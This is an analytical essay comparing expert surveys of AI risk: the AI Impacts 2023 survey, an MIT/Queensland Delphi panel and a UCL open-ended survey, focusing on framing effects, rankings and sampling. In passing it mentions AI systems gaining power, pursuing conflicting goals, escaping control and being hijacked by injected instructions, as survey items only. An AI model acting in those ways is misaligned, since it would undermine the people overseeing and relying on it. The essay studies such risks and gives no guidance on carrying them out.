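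The doubling of the median makes the effect look larger than it was. People tend to give round numbers, so many answer 5% or 10% and few answer anything in between. As a result, the median is 5% when 47% of people answer 10% or more, and 10% when 51% do. The means differ by only 3.2 percentage points, though chance would not easily produce a difference that large, since its standard error is about 1.2 points.

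Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to picture, or it may have reminded people of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked. It may also have frightened them, but the survey did not measure how anyone felt.

Earlier in the survey, all respondents answered a more general question about high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assumed such machines would exist one day and divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst category was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, compared with about 17% across the three extinction questions.

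AI Impacts says that all four questions got similar answers, which is true of the medians. The means differ, and this is harder to dismiss because nearly the same people answered both kinds of question. The "extremely bad" category also seems at least as broad as the extinction questions, so it should have received at least as much probability. People may have given it less because they also had to assign probability to four other outcomes. Or the questions in between, several of them about AI risk, may have raised the later answers, which would be a carry-over effect. The survey can't separate these explanations because everyone answered the general question first.

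### Why the survey can't rank the scenarios by probability

The concern ratings rank the eleven scenarios but the extinction probabilities don't, so comparing the two can't show whether the question changes the order. Grace and colleagues never asked how likely each scenario was, so we can't tell where false information or inequality would rank by probability. They also didn't ask how severe each scenario would be, so we can't separate the concern ratings into likelihood and severity.

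The survey did collect likelihoods for eleven possible traits of AI systems in 2043, but these can't replace the missing probabilities for the risks themselves. Most respondents thought it likely that at least some leading systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median likelihood below 50%. These traits might lead to harm, but a system could have any of them without a catastrophe following.

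Extinction has no exact counterpart on the list either. The two closest scenarios are a catastrophe caused by wrongly set goals and powerful AI systems reducing the role of humans in decisions. But a catastrophe could be far less severe than extinction, and humans could have a smaller role in decisions without being permanently disempowered.

Still, seventh and tenth may seem strangely low for these two scenarios, given that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance of something like extinction. Even if a researcher is certain that AI will spread false information, a 5% chance of extinction has the greater expected harm as long as extinction is more than 20 times as bad, and few people would doubt that it is. The researchers' concern may therefore seem not to follow expected harm.

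The figures don't support that conclusion, because the concern ranking is based on how many respondents were concerned, not how concerned they were. In the general question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If exactly those respondents thought the outcome deserved substantial concern, it would score 58%, well below the 71% for economic inequality, even if every respondent's concern matched the harm they expected. A scenario that divides researchers will rank below one that almost all of them take fairly seriously, however bad the first would be.

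The answer scale also can't show differences above its top rating, "extreme concern". Someone who thinks extinction is a thousand times worse than a flood of deepfakes may give both that rating.

The concern question also had a shorter time limit, thirty years, whereas one extinction question covered a hundred years and the other two had no limit. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5% over a century could put it at only 0.5% by 2053, and would then have much less reason for concern about the next thirty years.

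An analyst could settle part of this with the survey's public data, because nearly everyone who rated the eleven scenarios also answered one of the extinction questions. The analyst could check whether the people who gave extinction a high probability were the ones who rated the catastrophe as an extreme concern. If many people gave extinction 10% or more but thought the catastrophe deserved only "a little concern", that would be better evidence of a mismatch than the group totals. Grace and colleagues do not report this comparison, which would cover only one risk.

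### How sensitive the researchers were to wording

The largest wording effect in the survey was on timelines rather than risk. Some respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence, which concerns tasks, would arrive. Others estimated when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

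An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap therefore looks like an effect of wording, though the two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022 as well. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate could easily have led them to give a later date for all jobs.

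The answer format also affected forecasts of high-level machine intelligence. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away.

These effects could change a ranking of risks even if researchers' feelings stayed the same. The concern question covered the next thirty years, so it included a date 17 years away but not one 34 years away. The two scenarios about near-full automation are especially likely to be affected. A researcher who thinks about tasks may expect it around 2047 and consider it urgent, while one who thinks about occupations may expect it next century and see little reason for concern before 2053. The scenarios mention the automation of labour, which may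 have led people to think about occupations. That would help explain why these scenarios ranked so low.

Not every change of wording had an effect. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half of the respondents an extra example of such research, about reducing bias in AI models. The two halves gave almost identical answers. The example may have made little difference because 70% of respondents already wanted safety research to be prioritised more.

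*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys. Grace and colleagues go further and treat these effects as evidence that even the combined answer to a single question may not be an accurate guide. The experiments show that AI researchers' answers can depend heavily on wording. They changed the cause of extinction, the time limit, the unit of work, the answer format and a list of examples, but none was designed to vary emotion.

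### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not all researchers accept. He thought the survey focused on "How much should we worry?" when it should have encouraged a careful analysis of the risks.

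The complaint about the assumption applies to the general question but not to the three extinction questions, which ask only about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems". If the assumption had inflated people's answers, the general question should have produced the highest estimates, but it had the lowest mean of the four. Other differences between the questions could have hidden some inflation, but the high extinction estimates don't depend on the assumption.

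Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. One version of the question did name a rough mechanism, loss of control, and respondents who saw it gave higher probabilities. This suggests that adding a mechanism would not necessarily lower the estimates, though it doesn't answer van Erven's point that vague scenarios invite speculation.

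Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and noted that the survey did not ask them to justify their predictions. This objection is harder to answer, because Grace and colleagues estimate that the whole survey, which included forecasts on many other subjects, took a median of 16 minutes. According to the affect heuristic, people short of time should rely most on a general impression. An extinction probability could then express much the same feeling as a concern rating, in which case asking for a probability would not by itself make the judgment more analytical.

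Grace replied to Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. In its later FAQ, AI Impacts says people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and argues that even unreliable guesses can show this is false. It also argues that policymakers can't avoid guessing about the future, since any decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on guesses about its harms and benefits.

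These replies defend the survey as a record of what researchers think. Dietterich was more concerned with whether their answers are good evidence of how large the risk is, and AI Impacts largely agrees with him on that point. It says that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, and that the issues they raise often need dedicated analysis more than action based on the exact numbers.

AI Impacts also argues that people who disliked the questions did not skew the results by dropping out and leaving a more worried sample. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. Even if the 5% who quit had been the least worried of all, and another 5% who were equally unworried had skipped the extinction question, the medians would still have been 5%.

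People who write "5%" also may not mean 5%, since examples of rare events sharply lowered the public's estimates. AI Impacts replies that people would round a tiny probability to 0% or 1%, which is more convincing for the mean than for the median. On the first extinction question, 53% of respondents gave less than 10%. If all of them meant zero, the median would fall from 5% to zero, while the mean would fall by less than 5.3 percentage points (0.53 × 10) and would still be about 11%. So if small percentages can't be taken literally, the survey doesn't establish that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance, though it still shows that a large minority see a substantial danger.

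The 5% is also ambiguous. The questions covered human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, but Gizmodo reported the figure as the chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The version that specified loss of control had a median of 10%. AI Impacts says it can't tell how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, which suggests the share may be low.

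### A possible test for carry-over

The random split in the order of questions allows a partial test of Dietterich's worry that the questions themselves promote an alarming view. Half of the respondents rated the eleven scenarios just before the general question about advanced AI, which is the first to mention human extinction. The other half answered something else at that point.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the anonymised responses. An analyst could divide the respondents by whether they rated the scenarios, and compare how much probability the two groups gave to an extremely bad outcome. Any effect of rating the scenarios should be strongest on that question, because it came next. The analyst could then compare the groups' answers to the extinction questions near the end, allowing for which version each person saw. AI Impacts assigned the versions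 independently of the earlier questions, so they should be spread evenly across both groups.

The extinction questions received about 2,600 answers, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 2.6 percentage points between the means. The means for the questions about AI advances in general and about loss of control differ by slightly more than that.

If rating the scenarios raised the later extinction probabilities, thinking about dangers may have made extinction seem more plausible. If it lowered them, extinction may have seemed remote compared with the everyday harms. The two effects could also cancel out, since the list includes deepfakes and biased hiring as well as engineered viruses and an AI catastrophe.

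As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this analysis, although the tools for it exist. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the survey's forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. According to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the report came with open-source code that anyone can use for their own analyses.

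A carry-over effect would not show that fear was responsible, partly because the other half did not answer a neutral version of the same questions. The test could show whether rating the scenarios makes researchers more or less pessimistic about extinction, but to detect a change in the order of the risks, both groups would also have needed to give probabilities for the other scenarios.

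## A panel of 272 experts who gave both severity odds and top concerns

In a study published in June 2026, Saeri and colleagues asked the likelihood question missing from the AI Impacts survey. Between September and November 2025, they asked 272 specialists in AI risk how likely each of 24 risks was to cause various amounts of harm, and which of the 24 concerned them most. No other study comes as close to comparing a worry question with a probability question, although the two questions also differed in who answered them, what counted as harm and how people responded.

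### How the panel answered

Panel members needed at least two years' work in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. All but three had the work experience. AI Impacts, by contrast, recruited people who had published on AI in general. Some panel members had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more concerned about AI than other experts.

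The researchers ran a Delphi study, a multi-round survey in which experts can revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous responses. Participants answered in September, then read other experts' ratings and written reasons before the October and November rounds. Of the 272 participants, 214 finished all three rounds. Another expert's vivid comment might move a rating as much as a good argument, and the study can't separate the two effects.

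MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group that led the study with the University of Queensland, asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a risk over the next five years. Experts were to assume that organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. They spread 100 points across five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A severe outcome meant, for example, up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion, and a catastrophic one meant more than a million deaths or a loss of at least $100 billion. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that any of them reached.

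Financial losses spread over several years can count as a catastrophe on this scale, even if no one dies and no single disaster causes them. A loss of $100 billion over five years averages $20 billion a year, and one expert on false information argued that scams worldwide already cost far more than that. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", but the experts' figures also include outcomes that cause only financial losses.

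For the concern question, participants chose up to three of the 24 risks, unranked, that they were "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years". Saeri and colleagues preferred this to a full ranking partly because people who tested the survey said ranking risks beyond the top few felt artificial.

### Where the two rankings agree

The table shows the top five risks by each method. Mean severity is on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The last column gives the chance of catastrophe for the risk named in the severity column.

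| Place | By concern | Share naming it | By mean severity | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| 2 | Power centralization | 23.5% | Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| 3 | Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| 4 | Loss of consensus reality (tied) | 21.6% | Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
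| 5 | Dangerous capabilities (tied) | 21.6% | False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system with the wrong goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads companies or countries to release unsafe systems. "Loss of consensus reality" means that people no longer agree on basic facts because each sees different misinformation.

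Three risks appear in both top fives: weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization and dangerous capabilities. Two lists of five drawn at random from 24 risks would share one risk on average, and three or more only about 4% of the time. The panel's concerns were therefore related to the harm that specialists expected.

The order within each top five means much less. Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth on mean severity. The concern shares are also close, and fewer than 272 people may have answered that question. No whole number of people out of 272 gives 21.6%, but all five shares fit a total of 213, which is close to the number who finished the study. If 213 people answered, 57 named weapons and cyberattacks, 50 named power centralization, 47 named disinformation, and 46 named each of the other two, so four people separate second place from fifth. The gap between first and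 fifth is about 5 percentage points, only slightly larger than its standard error of about 4 points.

Some risks differed more between the two rankings. Competitive dynamics ranked second by mean severity but missed the top five for concern. The widest gap that Saeri and colleagues mention is for overreliance (trusting or depending on AI too much), which ranked eighth by concern and twentieth by severity.

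A gap of twelve places sounds like strong disagreement, but a single gap has little effect on the rank correlation, which is calculated as follows when there are no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of risks and d is the difference between a risk's two ranks. Suppose the rankings were identical except that overreliance fell from eighth to twentieth and the next twelve risks each moved up one place. The squared differences would add up to 12² + 12 × 1² = 156, and the rank correlation would still be 0.93.

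Saeri and colleagues do not report a rank correlation for the 24 risks. The ranks they discuss imply that it is at most about 0.91, but it could be as low as −0.4. Anyone could calculate it from the study's public data.

### Two severity rankings from the same answers

The severity answers don't produce a single ranking either. To get mean severity, the researchers multiply each level's number by its probability and add the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic. The five products add up to its mean severity:

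0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55

A risk can have high mean severity without being especially likely to cause a catastrophe. False information ranked fifth by mean severity, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. The chance was about 14% for governance failure, in which regulation doesn't keep up with AI, and about 17% for misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with people's. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports 17% for environmental harm, but its article also contradicts the paper by putting fraud first among the panel's concerns. All three risks had lower mean severity than false information. If the environmental harm figure is right, false information ranked eighth at best by chance of catastrophe.

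False information has a high mean severity because of its non-catastrophic outcomes. Excluding catastrophic outcomes, its average severity was about 3.2, compared with 3.1 for dangerous capabilities. The experts thought false information was less likely to cause a catastrophe, but expected it to do slightly more damage if no catastrophe occurred.

Axios mixed up the two rankings. The five risks it listed as having "the highest potential for catastrophe" are the top five by mean severity, so the list includes the risk of false information and leaves out misalignment.

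Mean severity also treats the five levels as evenly spaced, so moving from severe to catastrophic counts the same as moving from negligible to minor. The dollar losses are far from evenly spaced. If each loss is the smallest for its level, a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss has an expected cost of $1 billion, ten times that of a guaranteed severe loss, so a ranking by expected harm would follow the chance of catastrophe more closely than mean severity does.

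The panel's concerns look more consistent with the odds of catastrophe than with mean severity. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization each had at least an 18% chance of catastrophe, and all three were among the top five concerns. Competitive dynamics and false information had lower chances and were not in the top five, but both would look like mismatches if concern were compared only with mean severity.

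### Specialists and everyone else

Saeri and colleagues suggest two reasons why concern and severity differ. Risks outside an expert's own field may stand out more, or the severity scale may not measure everything that concerns people.

The first suggestion is possible because people rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, but could name any of the 24 as a concern. The number of these specialists ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, which means difficulty understanding how an AI system reaches its decisions. Weapons and cyberattacks had 84 specialists, so more than two thirds of the panel could name that risk as a top concern without having rated its severity.

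Of the 272 experts, 111 specialized in overreliance, more than for most risks on the list. The other 161 may have worried about it because they had watched friends or students rely on chatbots. But the specialists may also have known better than the others how often overreliance does no lasting harm, just as toxicologists see less danger than the public in small doses of a chemical. Either explanation would rank overreliance higher by concern than by severity, but only the first depends on salience.

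The experts don't seem to have simply named their own fields as their top concerns. Lack of transparency had the most specialists but was not among the top five concerns, while power centralization ranked second with only 80 specialists.

The severity ranking compares averages from different groups of people. If specialists in one field are more pessimistic than those in another, their risk will rank higher even if it is no more dangerous. Averages from small groups are also less stable. One person changing an answer from 10% to 90% would raise the average chance of catastrophe by 2.4 percentage points among the 34 environmental specialists, but by only 0.5 points among the 163 specialists in transparency.

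Comparing how often outsiders and specialists named overreliance would test the salience explanation. If outsiders named it much more often, its high rank among the concerns would be partly due to who was answering. If specialists named it just as often while rating its severity low, the reason for its high rank would have to be the questions.

### Concerns that the severity scale misses

The scale seems a poor fit for overreliance. The study's definition of that risk includes emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties, but none of the ten kinds of harm covers loneliness or dependence. An expert who considered these effects serious would have no obvious place to record them.

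Experts had trouble rating AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems themselves could be harmed. The instructions were to adapt the scale's entries on human rights. Several experts replied that their ratings reflected confusion about how to do this, not how important they thought the risk was, and Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts.

Rating each risk by its highest level of harm could also lower the rank of risks that cause several kinds of harm. A risk that does substantial damage to privacy, fairness and people's finances gets the same rating as one that does substantial damage to privacy alone. An expert naming a top concern, however, could add the damage together.

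At the other end of the scale, the top level, "catastrophic", includes both a million deaths and a threat to humanity's existence. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule, also at that level, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert who agrees has more reason to be concerned about power centralization than their severity answer can show.

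The concern question was about "causing harm" and set no minimum amount, so people who took it literally may have named risks almost certain to do some damage. MIT FutureTech also charts the chance that each risk causes at least substantial harm, which is 50% in its worked example, compared with 5% for catastrophe. Ranking risks by their chance of at least substantial harm might match the concern question more closely.

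The experts may also have imagined different futures when answering the two questions. The severity ratings above assume that nobody takes additional measures against AI risks, but the concern question specified no scenario. The experts also rated severity for a future in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In that future, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to about 7%, while the chances fell only to 12% for both weapons and cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities, and to 11% for power centralization. An expert who expected such efforts could reasonably leave competition out of their top three and keep the others, which matches the panel's top concerns.

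### The effect of choosing only three

Choosing three risks would not give the same order as rating each one, even if the same people had considered the same harms in the same future. Experts answered the concern question by choosing three risks, so a risk that everyone ranked fourth would get no votes.

The way the list divides the risks can therefore affect their ranking. Three items concern the quality of information: disinformation, loss of consensus reality and false information. An expert with one broad worry about the subject had to decide whether to use one choice on it or several. The first two items got 47 and 46 votes, so between 22% and 44% of respondents named at least one of them, depending on how many chose both. A single combined item could have ranked first or stayed near where these two are now.

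The "weapons and cyberattacks" risk overlaps with "dangerous capabilities" in the same way. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both. Between 27% and 48% of respondents named at least one of the two. Severity ratings don't have this problem, because giving points to one risk doesn't reduce the points available for another.

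The limit of three choices may also explain part of the result for competitive dynamics. A race between AI companies does most of its harm through other risks on the list, such as unsafe systems or new weapons. Someone with three choices may prefer to name those risks, while a specialist rating the race on its own can include all the harm that results from it.

A risk that divides experts can also get few votes, as it could in the AI Impacts ratings, and still have a high average probability. If 80% of experts give it a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other 20% give it 80%, the average is 20%, about as high as any in the study. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks with no past cases, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. The averages for these risks may be high partly because of a very worried minority.

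### What the experts meant by concern

The study did not measure emotion, and the team's material treats concern more as a judgment about priorities than as a feeling. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* presents the concern ranking as a guide to "which risks experts believe deserve the most attention". The question participants answered was less directly about which risks deserve concern.

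The experts gave mostly practical reasons. One chose unequal performance across social groups, loss of consensus reality, and weapons and cyberattacks "because they're already materialising". Another chose privacy and security because failures there make fraud, manipulation and attacks on infrastructure easier. A third named a security flaw that seemed impossible to fix completely, because language models process an attacker's instructions the same way as their owner's. These are reasons to prioritise a risk even if it isn't the most severe. But people can give a practical reason for a worry that began as a feeling, and the researchers chose which comments to publish partly for how clear and concrete they were.

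The expert who named weapons and cyberattacks then described phishing, cloned voices and other fraud, which the study lists as a separate risk. At least one vote for the panel's top concern therefore came from someone thinking about scams. Based on research on dread, we would expect a risk that brings to mind engineered viruses and autonomous weapons to rank first, but it is less clear that dread explains the result if some voters had fake phone calls in mind.

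Disinformation ranked third and loss of consensus reality joint fourth. Both fit dread research poorly, as did the similar scenarios at the top of the AI Impacts ratings. But some specialists on the panel connected these problems with mass death. One argued that a society without shared facts would lose the ability to coordinate against "species-level catastrophes". An expert can therefore name a risk that sounds undramatic in a list while having a terrible worst case in mind.

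The public data should allow a better comparison than the group rankings do. Participants claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks on average, so an analyst could check whether the top concerns each person named from those risks were also the ones they gave the highest chance of catastrophe. This would remove the differences between specialists and outsiders, and between groups of specialists. It would still compare a choice of three risks with separate ratings of each risk, and a question about any harm with one about catastrophe. If people's concerns did not match their own odds, an analyst could not tell from the data whether feeling was the reason, because participants never rated how the risks made them feel.

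## Open-ended worries and forecasts compared across AI surveys

The Delphi panel chose its top concerns from a list of 24 risks. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) instead asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They ran the survey in June and July 2024, published a first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025, and published their paper in March 2026. Of the 4,260 researchers in the final dataset, 3,718 answered the question.

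The table shows the four most common worries, along with two that concern advanced AI.

| Place | Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malicious use (people deliberately using AI to do harm) | 10.6% |
| 2 | Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| 3 | Misinformation | 8.8% |
| 4 | Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| 9 (tied) | Alignment and control of AI systems | 4.0% |
| 16 | Existential risk | 3.4% |

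The same survey included a list of possible harms, taken from a British government survey of the public. Researchers ticked the ways AI "could have a negative impact on people's lives". According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% ticked misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent, 59% cybercrime and 47% reduced social interaction.

Misinformation therefore came first on the list and third in the open answers, although the same people gave both. Cybercrime fell much further. Only 0.9% of the open answers mentioned fraud and 1.2% mentioned security, though some people who wrote about malicious use probably had cybercrime in mind. A list reminds people of harms they wouldn't have thought of, and lets them tick several. The list question was also about what AI could do, so someone could tick an item without worrying about it. Tech Brew nevertheless reported the list results as researchers'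 "top concerns".

### How coding affects the ranking

The UCL team had to sort the open answers by hand to count them. One researcher read 10% of the answers and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and assigned each answer up to three. The published shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer received roughly 1.4 categories.

Worries about advanced AI are spread across five of these codes: alignment and control (4.0%), existential risk (3.4%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). These add up to 12.0%, but answers given two or three of the codes are counted more than once, so the share of answers with at least one of the five is between 4.0% and 12.0%.

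The upper end is more likely. Four other codes, for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use of AI, add up to 26.8%. O'Donovan and colleagues say that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of these codes, so few had more than one. If the five codes for advanced AI overlapped as rarely, about 11% of answers had at least one, slightly more than the share for malicious use.

Not all of these answers were about extinction. The team coded one as "advanced AI" though it barely expresses a worry: "I think the most interesting one is AGI." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people.) Another mentions high-stakes decisions by AI that may not be aligned with human interests, which could refer to software in a hospital or a court.

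However, some answers about malicious use may have concerned mass death. Ananya Karanam, who describes being the survey's main coder, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the researchers who worried about misuse gave specific examples. Someone who wrote about AI in the wrong hands could have been thinking of fake news or an engineered virus.

The top two codes are also hard to tell apart. The paper's example of misuse, that AI "can be misused in the wrong hands", seems to fit malicious use just as well. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report how often a second coder would have chosen the same codes.

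Combining codes would also raise the rank of other worries. The four codes about how people use AI would still come first, with nearly 25%, but existential risk's sixteenth place depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Karanam presents its absence from the top ten as a corrective to media hype, but also says the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

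### Why few nominations and a 5% median are compatible

The 3.4% and 12% figures are consistent with the 5% median probability of extinction in the AI Impacts survey, because people can give one risk a substantial probability and still worry most about another. They can also be optimistic about AI overall. In the UCL survey, 54% of researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the reverse. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of their respondents thought good outcomes from machines that outperform people at every task were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48), gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

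The results of the two surveys are still hard to reconcile. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave outcomes as bad as extinction a probability of at least 10%. If they had answered the UCL question as the UCL respondents did, at most 12% would have named a worry about advanced AI. At least 26% (38 − 12) would then have given such outcomes at least a 10% chance but named a different worry. These answers would not contradict each other, but few people would say that a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction is a smaller expected harm than misinformation.

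Doubt that anyone will ever build AGI doesn't seem to be the main reason so few researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Of the 51% who agreed that AGI is inevitable, only about 5% named either one, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

Some researchers may have taken the worry question to be about the present, since it gave no date. Others may not have taken their own 10% estimate very seriously. Still others may have believed that estimate but felt little fear, as Loewenstein and colleagues would expect for a danger that seems distant and that nobody has experienced. Only this last explanation gives emotion an important role, and it would mean that the two kinds of survey differed because researchers felt too little fear, not too much.

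### Should surveys ask researchers for probabilities?

O'Donovan and colleagues think surveys should not ask AI researchers for the probability of extinction. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides the uncertainty and disagreement that are normal in science. It also fixes the subject in advance, so respondents can't raise other concerns.

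They support this with research by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who found that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. They also note that the organisation behind the AI Impacts survey is particularly interested in existential risk.

The argument about setting the subject in advance is convincing, because researchers who answered the open question wrote about hype, the ownership of AI companies and the taking of creators' work. None of these would have come up in answers to a question about extinction.

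Hidden disagreement is a better reason to object to reporting only a median than to asking for a probability. Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave a probability, and the answers ranged widely. An answer to the UCL question shows only which worry came first, so the probability question is more informative for measuring disagreement about extinction.

Even if researchers are poor forecasters, as the argument about privileged knowledge suggests, their forecasts can still accurately report what they believe. Karanam says the open answers were valuable for showing how researchers perceive risk, not for their predictive power, and probabilities can be useful in the same way.

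O'Donovan and colleagues speak well of one survey that asked for a prediction, though in words instead of numbers. In that survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% said that scaling up current methods was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The paper recommends that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already concern people "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The worry data alone can't justify this, because they don't measure how likely or harmful each risk is. The recommendation could be right for other reasons, for example if existing harms are easier to study and reduce.

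### Grace's criticism of the UCL sample

In October 2025 Katja Grace criticised UCL's survey in AI Impacts' FAQ. It had 53% more respondents than her own survey, but she argued that its methods were worse in most relevant ways. Its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for hers. The UCL researchers reported no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. They were not transparent about how they chose whom to survey, and they apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys.

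The UCL paper came out five months later and gives a response rate of 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because they count different people.

| Stage | Researchers | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited by email | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question about worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |

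In Grace's AI Impacts survey, 15% of the people invited answered at least one question, and 14% reached the end. The fairest comparison is between the 15% and UCL's 7.6%, or between the 14% and UCL's 5.3%. Either way, AI Impacts' rate was at least about twice as high, though more than four in five of the people it invited didn't take part.

The paper also answers some of Grace's other criticisms. The team found 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of a preprint repository between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited a random selection of them. It analyzed only completed surveys from people who had ticked a box consenting to take part. The team left out 1,058 completed surveys, possibly because they lacked this consent, in which case it had little choice.

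O'Donovan and colleagues don't answer the criticism about non-response. They acknowledge that people interested in their questions were probably more likely to respond, but they don't compare respondents with non-respondents. They also offered no payment, whereas AI Impacts paid $50, partly to attract people with little interest in the topic. AI Impacts also checked who responded, and found that women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and people who had been undergraduates in Asia at 84%.

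Who responds to a survey can change its ranking of worries, even when the groups do not differ much. In the UCL survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias, and 18% of respondents were women. If half had been women, bias would have risen from about 4.7% to 6%, and from eighth place to fifth. The share naming existential risk, 3.4%, is less sensitive to who responds. It represents about 126 answers, with a margin of error of roughly 0.6 percentage points from chance alone. If the true share were 20%, researchers who worry most about extinction would have to have been about seven times less likely to respond than everyone else.

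Grace criticizes the UCL team's sample, while the team criticizes the question in her survey. Both could be right. A share of nominations wouldn't measure the probability of extinction even if the sample were perfect, and a sample with a 4% response rate wouldn't become representative because the question improved.

### What attitude surveys add

Pew Research Center's 2025 survey included 1,013 AI experts. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Pew asked how positive people felt about AI's effects on various parts of society, as well as about governance and responsibility. The experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

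O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey in which Luye Bao and two colleagues found that 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2% of the public. This doesn't fit well with the affect heuristic, which predicts that people who see large benefits will see small risks. Perhaps scientists know enough about particular uses of AI to judge its risks and benefits separately, as Ganzach's financial analysts did with familiar assets.

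In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. P(doom) is informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at below 1%. To try to explain such differences, Field asked the surveyed experts how far they agreed with nine statements, but did not report their own probability estimates.

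About 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that these risks "are generally overstated". The two shares add up to 120%, so if everyone responded to both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. Someone might think the risk is exaggerated but still large enough for researchers to take seriously. High agreement that a risk deserves concern is therefore weak evidence of how likely people think it is.

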